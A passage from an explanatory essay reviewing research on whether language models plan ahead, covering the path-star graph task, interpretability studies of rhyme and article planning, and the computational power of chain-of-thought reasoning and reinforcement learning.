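| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

Writing the path backwards also worked for the smaller models on these graphs. Teacherless training was much less reliable. Mamba failed with it on every graph and the small transformer failed on all but the easiest, apparently because they couldn't fit even the training examples without a shortcut. Where it worked, GPT-2 learned the later nodes first, as we would expect from a network that works backwards from the goal.

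Bachmann and Nagarajan say that no checking program added afterwards can fix a model that has failed in this way. That seems too strong for their own task. A program could detect that a path ended at the wrong node and make the model try another, and with three paths it would need at most three attempts. But the program would then be doing the planning, and the number of possible routes grows quickly with each added choice. Ten three-way choices in a row make 3¹⁰, or 59,049, routes.

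### What makes the task hard

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure with a small transformer and 2 million training graphs. The transformer failed even when it had to predict only the first node, with no path to copy. Bachmann and Nagarajan got the same result in the final version of their paper. So the first node is hard to learn even without the shortcut. The shortcut doesn't actively interfere with learning it, but removes the help that the other nodes could have given.

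Frydenlund also proved that a transformer of the usual kind can solve the task if it has enough layers. The difficulty is therefore in learning the solution, and part of it comes from the shuffled connections. In the usual transformer, a position can't read later ones, so a network that traces a path needs one rule for when "1 8" comes before "8 5" in the prompt and another for when it comes after. An "encoder-only" transformer, in which every position can read every other, solved the shuffled task in 91 to 100 per cent of training runs. It was a larger version, and the training data included the same graph with different goals.

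At that point no standard language model had learned the shuffled task with ordinary training. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) then found several ways to make one learn it. Three of them are to hide or replace some of the true earlier nodes during training, to ask for nodes in the middle of a path as well as at the end, and to mix shorter and longer paths. Training on branching trees also works, even when the test uses only simple paths. All of these methods keep next-token prediction and teacher forcing.

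The result with mixed path lengths is the most informative, because the model could still copy every node after the first. According to Frydenlund, all these methods work by giving the model easier versions of the same problem. If the goal is only two steps from the start in some examples, the model can find the first node in those with a single backward lookup, and it can build on that for longer paths. The original design has no such examples because every path is the same length and the goal is always at the end of its path.

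Frydenlund also doubts that the task is mainly about planning. In one experiment, the model had to start by listing each path's first node with its end node. It could identify and sort the first nodes, but usually couldn't follow a path from one to its end, even though that involves no choice between routes. The model learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. The hard part seems to be reassembling a path from scattered connections.

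These results refute the claim that next-token training cannot teach a model to solve path-star graphs. However, the baseline still didn't learn graphs with nine nodes after Frydenlund trained it on 100 million fresh examples, so more data of the same kind is not enough. All the successful methods also became unreliable as the graphs grew, and the study only tested graphs with at most five paths of at most 15 nodes. Frydenlund can't yet explain why the model needs the easier versions.

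Changing the training text can achieve something similar. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) copied a later part of the path and inserted it, between special markers, before the first choice. In the example above, the model might see "7 [8] 1 8 5". They mixed these examples with normal ones and trained with ordinary teacher forcing. On graphs with two, five and twenty paths of five nodes, accuracy rose from 50, 20 and 5 per cent respectively to 100 per cent, even when the model wrote the path directly, with no inserted node. On graphs with two paths of ten nodes, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent when the model answered directly, but reached 91 per cent when it first wrote its own subgoal.

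### The same kind of graph, held in the weights

In all these experiments, the prompt contains a new graph each time. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2026), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues instead had models memorise a single, very large path-star graph. The training data contained every connection, in both directions, and the complete paths to some of the end nodes. In the test, the model received an end node whose full path was not in the training data and had to write the path to it from the start node.

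Transformers and Mamba both succeeded on graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes and paths of up to ten steps, even when the path examples trained them to predict only the first node. Accuracy on unseen paths reached 100 per cent on some graphs. By the earlier argument, this should have been close to impossible, because the model had to combine up to ten lookups and got no credit for getting only some of them right.

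Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that the model finds the first node in one step rather than through ten lookups. As it memorises the connections, the vectors for nodes on the same path move closer together, so it can choose the neighbour of the start whose vector is most similar to that of the end node. They call this geometric memory. It also appeared when they trained only on single connections, with no complete paths. When they froze the vectors at random values, the model could no longer learn to find the first node. They acknowledge in their title that they can't fully explain why training arranges the vectors this way when a plain table of connections would fit the data just as well.

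This is strong evidence that next-token training can teach a model to make a distant connection without step-by-step help. The original task remains unsolved because its labels change with every prompt, so the model can't learn a useful arrangement of them in its weights. Similarly, a model may have learned how the parts of a popular programming library fit together, but it has to work out the structure of local data, such as a private codebase, from the prompt. Private code at least has meaningful names, which path-star graphs lack.

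### Objectives that look further ahead

Another response, multi-token prediction, changes the training objective by adding output layers that predict tokens beyond the next one. At node 7 in the example, one of these layers has to predict 8 without having seen 1, so it can't use the copying shortcut. Working backward from the goal now lowers the loss. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used a variant of this method to train its V3 model.

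In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026) argue that predicting exact tokens far ahead is too difficult to be useful for training. Earlier work had found that multi-token prediction helped with programming only in models above roughly 1 to 3 billion weights, and that predicting four tokens ahead worked better than predicting eight. Zuhri and colleagues propose token-order prediction, in which the model ranks the tokens in its vocabulary by how soon they will appear. At node 7, it should rank 1 ahead of 8, and 8 ahead of 5. They report that this method solves star graphs on which next-token prediction, multi-token prediction and DeepSeek's variant all fail.

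Teoh and colleagues train the model to predict its own activations. A small additional network receives the final activation vector at one position, along with the next token, and predicts the vector at the following position. This network can't look up connections in the prompt, so the vector must contain whatever is needed to predict the rest of the path. The method, called next-latent prediction, solved close to 100 per cent of graphs of three types: two paths of ten nodes, five paths of five nodes and seven paths of seven nodes. Multi-token prediction and two related methods each fell short of that on at least one type. The comparison used the original 200,000 training graphs, and Teoh and colleagues point out that some earlier methods had done better with a constant supply of new ones.

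### From star graphs to ordinary text

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same failure affects storytelling. In their example, Bob turns against his friend Alex, and the story later reveals that Bob was a double agent. The writer had to decide this before writing the betrayal. A model in training has already seen the betrayal when it reaches the explanation, so it may learn to explain past events without learning to prepare for future ones. They haven't tested this. They also say they did not show the failure in very large models, and that it's unclear whether it occurs in ordinary text generation.

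Some evidence of poor lookahead also comes from a task other than path-star, the number game Countdown, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, they can make 24 from 90, 8, 20 and 50 with the steps 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. The first step is useful only because of the last. Teoh and colleagues trained models from scratch on 500,000 such problems. Models trained with next-token prediction solved 33.1 per cent of the test problems, compared with 57.3 per cent for the best version of multi-token prediction and 58.7 per cent for next-latent prediction. Most calculation mistakes were in the final equation, where a model that had chosen badly earlier would write a false sum that gave the target. Next-token training therefore taught some lookahead here, but less than models could learn from the same data.

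On ordinary text, the gains are much smaller. Teoh and colleagues also trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Next-latent prediction averaged 59.21 per cent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.82 for next-token prediction, and multi-token prediction brought no improvement. In Zuhri and colleagues' experiments on models with 7 billion weights, token-order prediction beat next-token prediction on seven of nine standard benchmarks. After further training on mathematics and code, it did better on one mathematics test and worse on the other. These small gains are only weak evidence that next-token training already teaches enough lookahead, because most of these benchmarks test knowledge and short inferences.

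Frydenlund's results give a better reason to doubt that the path-star failure is typical of large models. Varied text contains many easier versions of hard problems, such as short proofs and stories whose twist comes a sentence after its setup. It also contains worked solutions that state the intermediate steps before the answer, much like writing the path backwards first. The original task lacks these features, and models could learn it once Frydenlund and others added them. The failure is more plausible for an unfamiliar kind of problem whose labels carry no meaning and whose first step depends on a long chain of later ones, especially if the model has to answer immediately.

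Reinforcement learning after pretraining wouldn't automatically fix such a case. It rewards answers the model generates itself, so the model has no true path to copy from. But on a path-star graph, the reward would still depend entirely on choosing the right first node, and a model that answered directly would face the same all-or-nothing search. In large models trained on varied text, researchers can look for planning directly in the activations, and have found some cases of it.

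## Do models plan ahead before they write?

A model plans ahead if something in its activations both causes a particular word or idea to appear later in the text, beyond the very next token (forward planning), and shapes the words in between so that they lead up to it (backward planning). *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses these two conditions to define latent planning, where "latent" means that the plan exists only in the activations and the model doesn't write it down.

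When a model processes "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would be forward planning. The sentence can't show backward planning, in which a planned word affects the words before it, because a model would write "is" whatever the capital was. "He is an accountant" could show it, because the article depends on the profession that follows.

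### Why reading a future word is not enough

Some earlier researchers trained probes to predict a model's later words from its current activations, and took accurate predictions as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen object that a model writing 0, 2, 4, 6 would pass this test. A probe could learn to predict the number five places later, even though the model only has to add two each time.

The researchers also tried the method on stories, giving models the opening sentence of a children's story and asking for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. In Llama-3 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers then replaced all activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the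 output switched to that other animal in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, and usually the original animal remained.

So the activations the probe read mostly did not determine the animal. The model could still read the story's opening at the other positions, and may have got the animal from there. The sentences also show little preparation. One introduced "a small, curious fox", where the words before "fox" would also fit a cat.

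### Computing for a later token

An activation can be useful later without being part of a plan. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways an activation can help with later predictions. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help with the current prediction because it may help with a later one. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the current prediction, and the result happens to be useful later as well. For example, recognising that a text is a bread recipe helps to predict the next word, and will still help twenty words later.

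Training can encourage pre-caching because errors at later tokens also correct the computation at earlier positions. If θᵢ stands for the weights as the network uses them at position i, and ℓⱼ for the error at position j, the total correction is

gradient = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ over all j ≥ i

The terms with j = i improve the prediction at the current position, and those with j > i adjust the computation there to improve later predictions. Wu and colleagues trained some models without the j > i terms, which they call myopic training. If a myopic model predicts as well as an ordinary one, breadcrumbs are enough. If it does worse, the difference measures how much pre-caching helps.

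The researchers first built a task that rewards pre-caching. The model reads a series of random numbers x and usually just has to repeat the current one. With probability p, it must instead output the sum of sin(10x) for the ten previous numbers. A two-layer transformer can hardly compute ten sines at once, so it works better if it computes and stores one at each position. When p = 0.01, each sine has about a 90 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰) of never being needed. The ordinary model still learned to compute them, and its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

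On ordinary language, by contrast, myopic training did little harm to small models such as GPT-2, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models and was no longer negligible in Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights.

Pre-caching and planning only partly overlap. A stored sine is computed in advance, but it isn't a goal that the next few outputs lead up to. A representation of "accountant" just before "an" helps predict the next token, so even myopic training could produce it. The weak pre-caching in GPT-2 therefore doesn't rule out short plans like this. A rhyme word that a model picks before starting a line is harder to explain without pre-caching, because it may not help much until near the end of the line.

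### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes in advance. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line freely and choosing a word that rhymed and fit the mention of a carrot only at the end.

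When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model tended to end the line with "habit". When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, "green" became a likely ending even though it doesn't rhyme with "grab it". Making the same change at any other token had no effect.

The planned word also influenced the words before it. At the line break, the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which made the word "like" more probable. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison. This is backward planning, because a line about hunger needs "like a" to end in "rabbit" but not to end in "habit".

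The team then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the "rabbit" injection produced "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Other lines did less to prepare for the word, such as one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". The 70 per cent figure therefore measures how often researchers could make the model end on a chosen word, not how well the model prepared for it or how often it makes such plans on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan or their method misses some plans.

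### Rhymes in 23 open models

Only Anthropic can inspect Claude's activations, so other researchers studied models whose weights anyone can download. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 such models from Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion weights each.

They used a simpler intervention called steering. To change a rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they ran a model on 85 lines ending in each sound and recorded the activations at one position, such as the last word. The steering vector is the scaled difference between the two averages:

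v = 1.5 × (average for "-ight" lines − average for "-ing" lines)

They added this vector at a single token and in a single layer while the model read a new first line, then let it write the second line without further changes. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", the 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" with it. In most of the models, steered lines had the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines had the original one.

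To test backward planning, the researchers deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the same model to supply the missing word. In one case it received only "And stood for years, enduring every", with no sign that the next word should rhyme with "brick". If it still writes "trick" more often than chance would predict, the wording of the line must favour that rhyme. All 23 models beat chance. Lines written while a model was steered towards a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original.

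Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning, their term for latent planning, is "a universal mechanism" and is present in models with as few as 1 billion weights. The test shows that the words before the rhyme adapt to it, but perhaps only the last few words do. In "bathed in a golden light", it is largely the word "golden" that prepares for "light", and a model could choose "golden" only when the line is nearly over. The vector may also carry some subject matter as well as sound, since lines that end in "-ight" often mention night or light.

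### How a model gets to "an accountant"

The choice between "a" and "an" allows a cleaner test, because one token reveals whether the model has taken the next word into account. To find out whether models really derive "an" from "accountant", Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Like Lindsey and colleagues, they traced features in a more readable approximation of each network and then intervened on the real one. In the 14-billion-weight model, they found this sequence:

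1. When the model reaches "is", the description of the job activates features for accounting.
2. These activate features that make the word "accountant", or its beginning "acc", more likely.
3. The accountant features also activate features that promote "an".
4. The model writes "an", and "accountant" follows.

Switching off the accountant features made the model less likely to write "an" in cases it had previously gotten right. When a model had wrongly preferred "a", making these features five times stronger greatly improved its answers. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. The interventions had almost no effect when the correct article was "a". Since "a" is far more common, the model can use it by default and needs the plan mainly when "an" is correct.

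The accountant features raise the probability of "an" mostly through the features for the article, rather than directly. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the accountant features again while holding all the other features fixed, the effect was much weaker. They also found similar planning features for the prompt "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the number 1 determines whether the model should write "is" or "are". This result is harder to explain by the possibility that the model treats a phrase such as "an accountant" as a single long word.

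The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights always chose "a", which is right for 77 per cent of the prompts. The 14-billion-weight model got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right, and the models of intermediate size fell in between. Smaller models failed even when they could work out the answer. In the dog example, they could do the subtraction but wrote things like "there are 1 dog" because they didn't use the result one word earlier, when choosing between "is" and "are".

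Maar and colleagues found signs of the same ability in smaller models. They steered answers from "an eye" towards "a heart", and the article shifted towards "a" in all 23 models. They also asked Gemma 3 27B how many keys remain if there were 7 and someone lost 4. When they steered the model towards the answer 1, it wrote "is" in 93 per cent of runs and "1" in 58 per cent. When they added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1". The verb alone therefore can't explain the wrong number, so the steering must also have changed a representation of the answer.

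This is good evidence that models can plan one word past the next token. How well they do this depends on the language and the model. On Spanish prompts that required "el" or "la", Qwen-3 had few planning features, and the interventions had little effect.

### Rhymes that arrive late

Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models couplets to complete and found much less planning than Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60 per cent of the time. After the line "Fury burns where calm once stayed", it wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". There was little sign of a planned ending when it began the line. About halfway through, features that respond near the end of a line of verse became active. These caused the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound "-ayed", which eventually led to "laid".

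When the researchers strengthened the near-end-of-line features, the larger models produced a rhyme more than two words early. When they replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound, the 14-billion-weight model used the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of couplets. This result meets the condition for forward planning.

To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word of each line and compared lines written with and without the swap. They kept steering the model towards the new rhyme and had it fill in the missing word. The model was just as likely to produce the new rhyme in either case. So although the swap had changed some of the earlier words in the second line, those changes did not make the new rhyme more likely.

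The researchers did find a few shorter plans. In some couplets that ended with "in the night", a feature for "night" was active before the model had written the whole phrase. Adding such features to unrelated stories sometimes produced phrases like "had a recurring dream" instead of "dream" alone. In the largest model, about 10 per cent of the steered stories contained the target word, stayed coherent and prepared for the word in this way.

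### What happens at the line break

If a model chooses its rhyme before starting the second line, the line break is a natural place to store it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion weights. They trained probes to predict the rhyme word from activations at different positions. In the largest model of each family, the probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first token of the second line.

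The researchers then tested whether the models use this information. They ran each model on two versions of a line, one ending in "fright" and the other in "fear". During the "fright" run, they replaced the activations at the line break with those from the "fear" run and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". This clearly worked only in Gemma-3-27B, where the rate of rhymes with "fear" peaked at 0.63 when they replaced the activations in layer 33. In the other models, the rate was close to zero, although almost all of them switched rhymes when the researchers replaced the activations at the last word instead of the line break.

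The peak of 0.63 comes from only five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.40 to 0.90. But Ma and Rui repeated the experiment with steering and more data, and among the largest models of the three families, they again found an effect at the line break only in Gemma-3-27B. They traced most of the effect to five attention heads, which copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Maar and colleagues had earlier also found strong steering effects at the line break only in Gemma models, namely Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

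Results from smaller models can mislead if it isn't clear exactly where in the text the intervention was made. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) initially presented results from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B as a replication of the planning position in Claude. In a July correction, Jacopin explained that the intervention works at the last token of the prompt and has no effect at the line break. When a feature for "around" was added at that last token, after "And found a hidden passage", the word's probability rose from almost zero to 0.46. But the rhyme word comes immediately afterwards, so the experiment shows how the model chooses its next token and doesn't meet the definition of planning.

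### Why the studies disagree

The studies tested different things, which explains much of the gap between "universal" and "rare".

| Study | What the researchers changed in the couplets | How they tested the words in between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Features for one word, at the line break | Compared the wording for different planned words | Clear examples in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with planned words found in about half of the poems |
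| Maar and colleagues | The rhyme sound, mostly at the last word of the first line | Removed the first line and regenerated the rhyme | Above chance in all 23 models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | The rhyme sound, at the end of the first line | Checked whether the new wording favoured the new rhyme | Little backward planning in models up to 14 billion weights |
| Ma and Rui | All activations at the last word or the line break | No separate test | Clear use of the line break in 1 of 14 models |

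The position where the activations are changed matters most. Changing them at the last word is a bit like editing that word in the prompt. If the activations at "brick" now resemble those at "rain", a model that selects a rhyme only at the end of its line will still match the new sound, so a changed rhyme doesn't show that the model planned it. The line break has no sound, so if changing the activations there changes the rhyme, that is better evidence of planning. Failure to change the rhyme there doesn't rule out a plan formed at another position.

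A rhyme sound is also a much less specific goal than a word. In Claude, researchers could implant the specific word "rabbit". When Maar and colleagues steered towards the specific word "night" or "light", they could change its probability by at most 20 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma 3 27B. They suspect that planning for specific words emerges only in larger models.

The two tests of backward planning also differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering in place, so the model could find the new rhyme at the last moment however the second line was worded, and the wording could make little difference. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so even one helpful adjective can raise the score.

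Maar's results are convincing evidence that even small models adjust the words just before a rhyme or an answer to fit it. They don't show that all of these models pick a rhyme word before the line begins. The evidence that a model does this is strongest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the two Gemma models show partial signs of it.

### How far ahead, and how firmly

In most of these experiments, the plan covers one to a few words. Even in Gemma 2 9B, which uses the line break, rhyme information becomes influential only late in the second line. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry much of this information to the second line. The heads attend to the first line's ending throughout the second line, but they usually affect word choice only towards the end.

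Models usually have less need to choose a specific later word in advance when writing ordinary text than when writing rhyming couplets. Ma and Rui trained probes on passages from a large, general text collection to predict the token a model would write several places later. Accuracy fell with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a baseline that used only token frequency. The probes did far better on couplets, where the rhyme word came an average of about eight tokens after the line break. Models therefore seem to represent distant words when the task calls for it. But the probes were linear and predicted only exact tokens, so they could have missed a plan to change the subject or reach a certain conclusion.

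A model's plan can also remain unsettled as it writes. Claude had both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, and the words it wrote next helped determine which one it used. Hanna and Ameisen tested what happens when the text contradicts a plan by giving models the wrong article, as in "Someone who handles financial records is a", where the expected noun is "accountant". Qwen-3 models above 4 billion weights wrote the expected noun more than 80 per cent of the time after the right article, but even the best models did so only 30 to 40 per cent of the time after the wrong one.

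This flexibility can cause mistakes. If the correct answer to a problem about dogs is 3 but the text already says "there is", the two largest Qwen-3 models tend to write "1", which fits the verb but is the wrong answer. Smaller models write the correct number even though it doesn't fit the verb. Software often picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, so one unlucky choice can disrupt a short plan in the same way.

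### Why models don't plan more

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn because a model needs separate mechanisms for tasks such as choosing an article and leading up to a rhyme. It may exhaust easier ways of reducing its loss first. Teacher forcing further reduces the need to plan, because a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives "an" from the true text and never has to finish a sentence it started badly. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs might therefore encourage more planning, though Hanna and Ameisen's experiments don't test this.

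The evidence is mixed on whether training models to follow instructions improves planning. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in models trained this way. Hanna and Ameisen found that in Qwen-3, this training greatly helped with "is" and "are", but models without it did slightly better with "a" and "an".

Size generally helps models plan ahead, but it isn't enough on its own. Llama-3.1-70B has more than twice as many weights as Gemma-3-27B but doesn't use the line break in a comparable way. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, and none of these experiments covers the strongest models of 2026, which may plan further ahead. Those models can also write out a plan before they answer, and the written plan stays in the context, where it can influence every later token.

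## What do reasoning tokens add before an answer?

Current assistants often work through a hard question by writing hundreds or thousands of tokens before they answer. These reasoning tokens form the chain of thought. The same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, with the same weights and number of layers, but the extra tokens let it do more steps one after another.

### A ball under five cups

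A performer puts a ball under the first of five cups in a row and then swaps pairs of cups. The prompt lists the swaps by position: 1 and 3, 3 and 4, 2 and 5, 4 and 2, 5 and 2, 1 and 3. The model has to work out where the ball ends up.

A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap produces "3, 4, 4, 2, 5, 5". To write each number, it needs only the last number it wrote and the next swap on the list. Attention can fetch both, and a few layers are enough to combine them. A list of 600 swaps takes 600 such steps, but the number of layers needed for each step doesn't grow with the list.

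A model that answers immediately has to do all the work in one forward pass. If it follows the ball at one swap per layer, a 40-layer network can handle 40 swaps. It could handle more by merging neighbouring swaps. Swapping 1 and 3 and then 3 and 4 has the same effect as one move that sends 1 to 4, 4 to 3 and 3 to 1. Merging in pairs could reduce 64 swaps to 32, then to 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, in only six rounds. But the network needs another round each time the list doubles, and it can't add layers.

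Writing the position down avoids this limit because each new forward pass starts from the written result and can use all its layers for the next swap.

### What a transformer can compute

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, makes this precise. The relevant class for a single forward pass is TC⁰, the class of problems that very shallow circuits can solve. Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) defines a circuit as a set of connected gates without loops. In TC⁰, the gates are NOT, AND, OR and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A gate can have any number of inputs. Each input length n has its own circuit. The number of gates may grow like a power of n, but the depth, which is the longest path from input to output, must stay below a fixed bound for all n.

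Standard models of transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if they answer immediately. To prove this, researchers replace every operation in a layer with a small circuit of fixed depth, using MAJORITY gates for the averages that attention computes. Since the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the whole circuit is fixed too. TC⁰ includes some useful problems, such as multiplying two long numbers. But tracking a ball under five cups is outside it, unless a widely believed conjecture is false. (With fewer cups, there are shortcuts that work at a fixed depth.)

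Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what changes when the model may write first. Let f(x) be the token that a transformer writes after the text x. Writing k tokens means applying f repeatedly and adding each result to the text:

f⁰(x) = x, and fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) followed by f(fᵏ(x))

Let CoT(t(n)) be the set of yes/no problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens for an input of length n. TIME(t(n)) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in a number of steps proportional to t(n). Merrill and Sabharwal prove that

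TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

where the right-hand side ignores logarithmic factors. If t(n) is a polynomial, such as n³, then t(n)² + n² is a polynomial too. With polynomially many reasoning tokens, these transformers therefore solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

| Reasoning tokens for an input of length n | What the transformers can solve |
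|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Also everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can track, such as the ball under five cups |
| About n² | Also whether a route through one-way connections leads from one point to another |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

In the proof, each token records one step of the Turing machine, including the symbol it wrote on its tape and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to work out that position, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and reads the symbol it wrote.

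This construction is somewhat idealised. Attention gives equal weight to the positions it selects and none to the others, a position can't attend to itself, and each layer can normalise selected parts of its input separately. Both directions of the proof also assume that the network's numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length, which is just enough to count positions. The claim that reasoning tokens add power also depends on unproven conjectures. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has even proved that TC⁰ and P are different.

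The limit on immediate answers applies to every choice of weights, so training can't remove it. The result for P guarantees only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them, as with the path-star graphs, which a transformer could solve in principle but usually failed to learn. Both results concern inputs of unlimited length, so they don't establish whether a particular model can track 50 swaps. They do show that Kambhampati's argument about constant time per token holds for immediate answers but not for a model that can write as much as it needs.

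### The same models with and without a chain of thought

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, tested the difference on graphs. Their prompt lists the connections of two separate but identical networks in random order, then names a starting point and two possible destinations. Exactly one destination is reachable, so guessing is right half the time. They tested three open models with 32 billion weights each: Qwen3-32B, s1-32B and a version of Alibaba's Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning text from its R1 model. All three did about as well as guessing without a chain of thought, and reached very high accuracy with a long one. They needed roughly a thousand tokens to do noticeably better than chance, partly because they first described their general approach at length.

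Test-time computation is the computing a model does when it answers, rather than in training. A developer can use it for one long chain of thought or for many short ones, followed by a majority vote. In these experiments, voting hardly helped when the chains were too short, because a majority vote among random guesses is no better than a single guess. Mirtaheri and colleagues also prove a version of this, assuming that TC⁰ doesn't contain every problem that a computer with very little memory can solve. A vote over many chains of fixed length only adds a MAJORITY gate to shallow circuits, so the system stays within TC⁰. In the experiments, once the chains were long enough, adding votes improved accuracy with less computation than lengthening the chains further, because each new token in a chain has to attend to all the earlier ones.

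The researchers also trained small four-layer transformers to write different kinds of chains. Some learned to write the shortest path to the destination, some a complete search with wrong turns and dead ends, and some only the search's final route, without the dead ends. On the largest graphs, the models trained on complete searches always reached the correct destination, those trained on final routes did so 11 per cent of the time, and those trained on shortest paths never did. The shortest-path models couldn't tell at a junction which branch would lead onwards, much like the models that had to choose the first node of a path-star graph. A model that writes out a search doesn't need to know this in advance, because it can try a branch and come back.

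Mirtaheri and colleagues chose a task that requires many steps in sequence, so the effect is probably larger here than on most everyday questions. The 32-billion-weight models had also been trained to use long chains of thought, so answering immediately may have been unusually hard for them. This kind of comparison also can't separate the effect of the tokens' content from the effect of the extra computation they allow. Experiments with filler tokens are designed to do that.

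### From prompts to rewards

People first got models to write chains of thought by changing the prompt. In 2022, researchers showed that many models did better on multi-step problems if the prompt included worked solutions, or just an instruction to think step by step. The models' weights stayed the same. The models were continuing the text in the style the prompt suggested, and had not been trained to produce chains of thought that led to correct answers.

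*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) credits OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, as the first model to show that reinforcement learning could produce reasoning on a large scale. DeepSeek-R1 and many others followed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the method suits problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. In the usual setup, described in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the model writes its reasoning between two markers and then gives a final answer. A program extracts the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't.

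Suppose the question is 17 × 24, and the model makes four attempts that end in 408, 398, 428 and 408. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. A popular algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compares each attempt with the others in its group. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula for an attempt's advantage:

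Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards + ε)

The constant ε is tiny and prevents division by zero. Here the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Leaving out some refinements, training then changes the weights in the direction

Σ Aᵢ ∇ log P(yᵢ | x)

where x is the question, yᵢ is the full text of an attempt, and ∇ stands for the direction that increases the quantity after it fastest. The model becomes more likely to write the first and fourth texts and less likely to write the other two. If only one of the four attempts had been correct, its advantage would have been 1.73 and the others' −0.58, so a rare success gets a stronger push.

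Pretraining uses almost the same calculation, but the texts come from people and each counts as +1. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the texts, and their weight depends on the result. The objective therefore no longer rewards resemblance to existing text. A solution that ends in 408 gets the full reward, even if it is unlike anything a person has written. A perfect imitation of a textbook gets nothing if it ends in 398. The model still outputs one token at a time, because P(yᵢ | x) is the product of its next-token probabilities.

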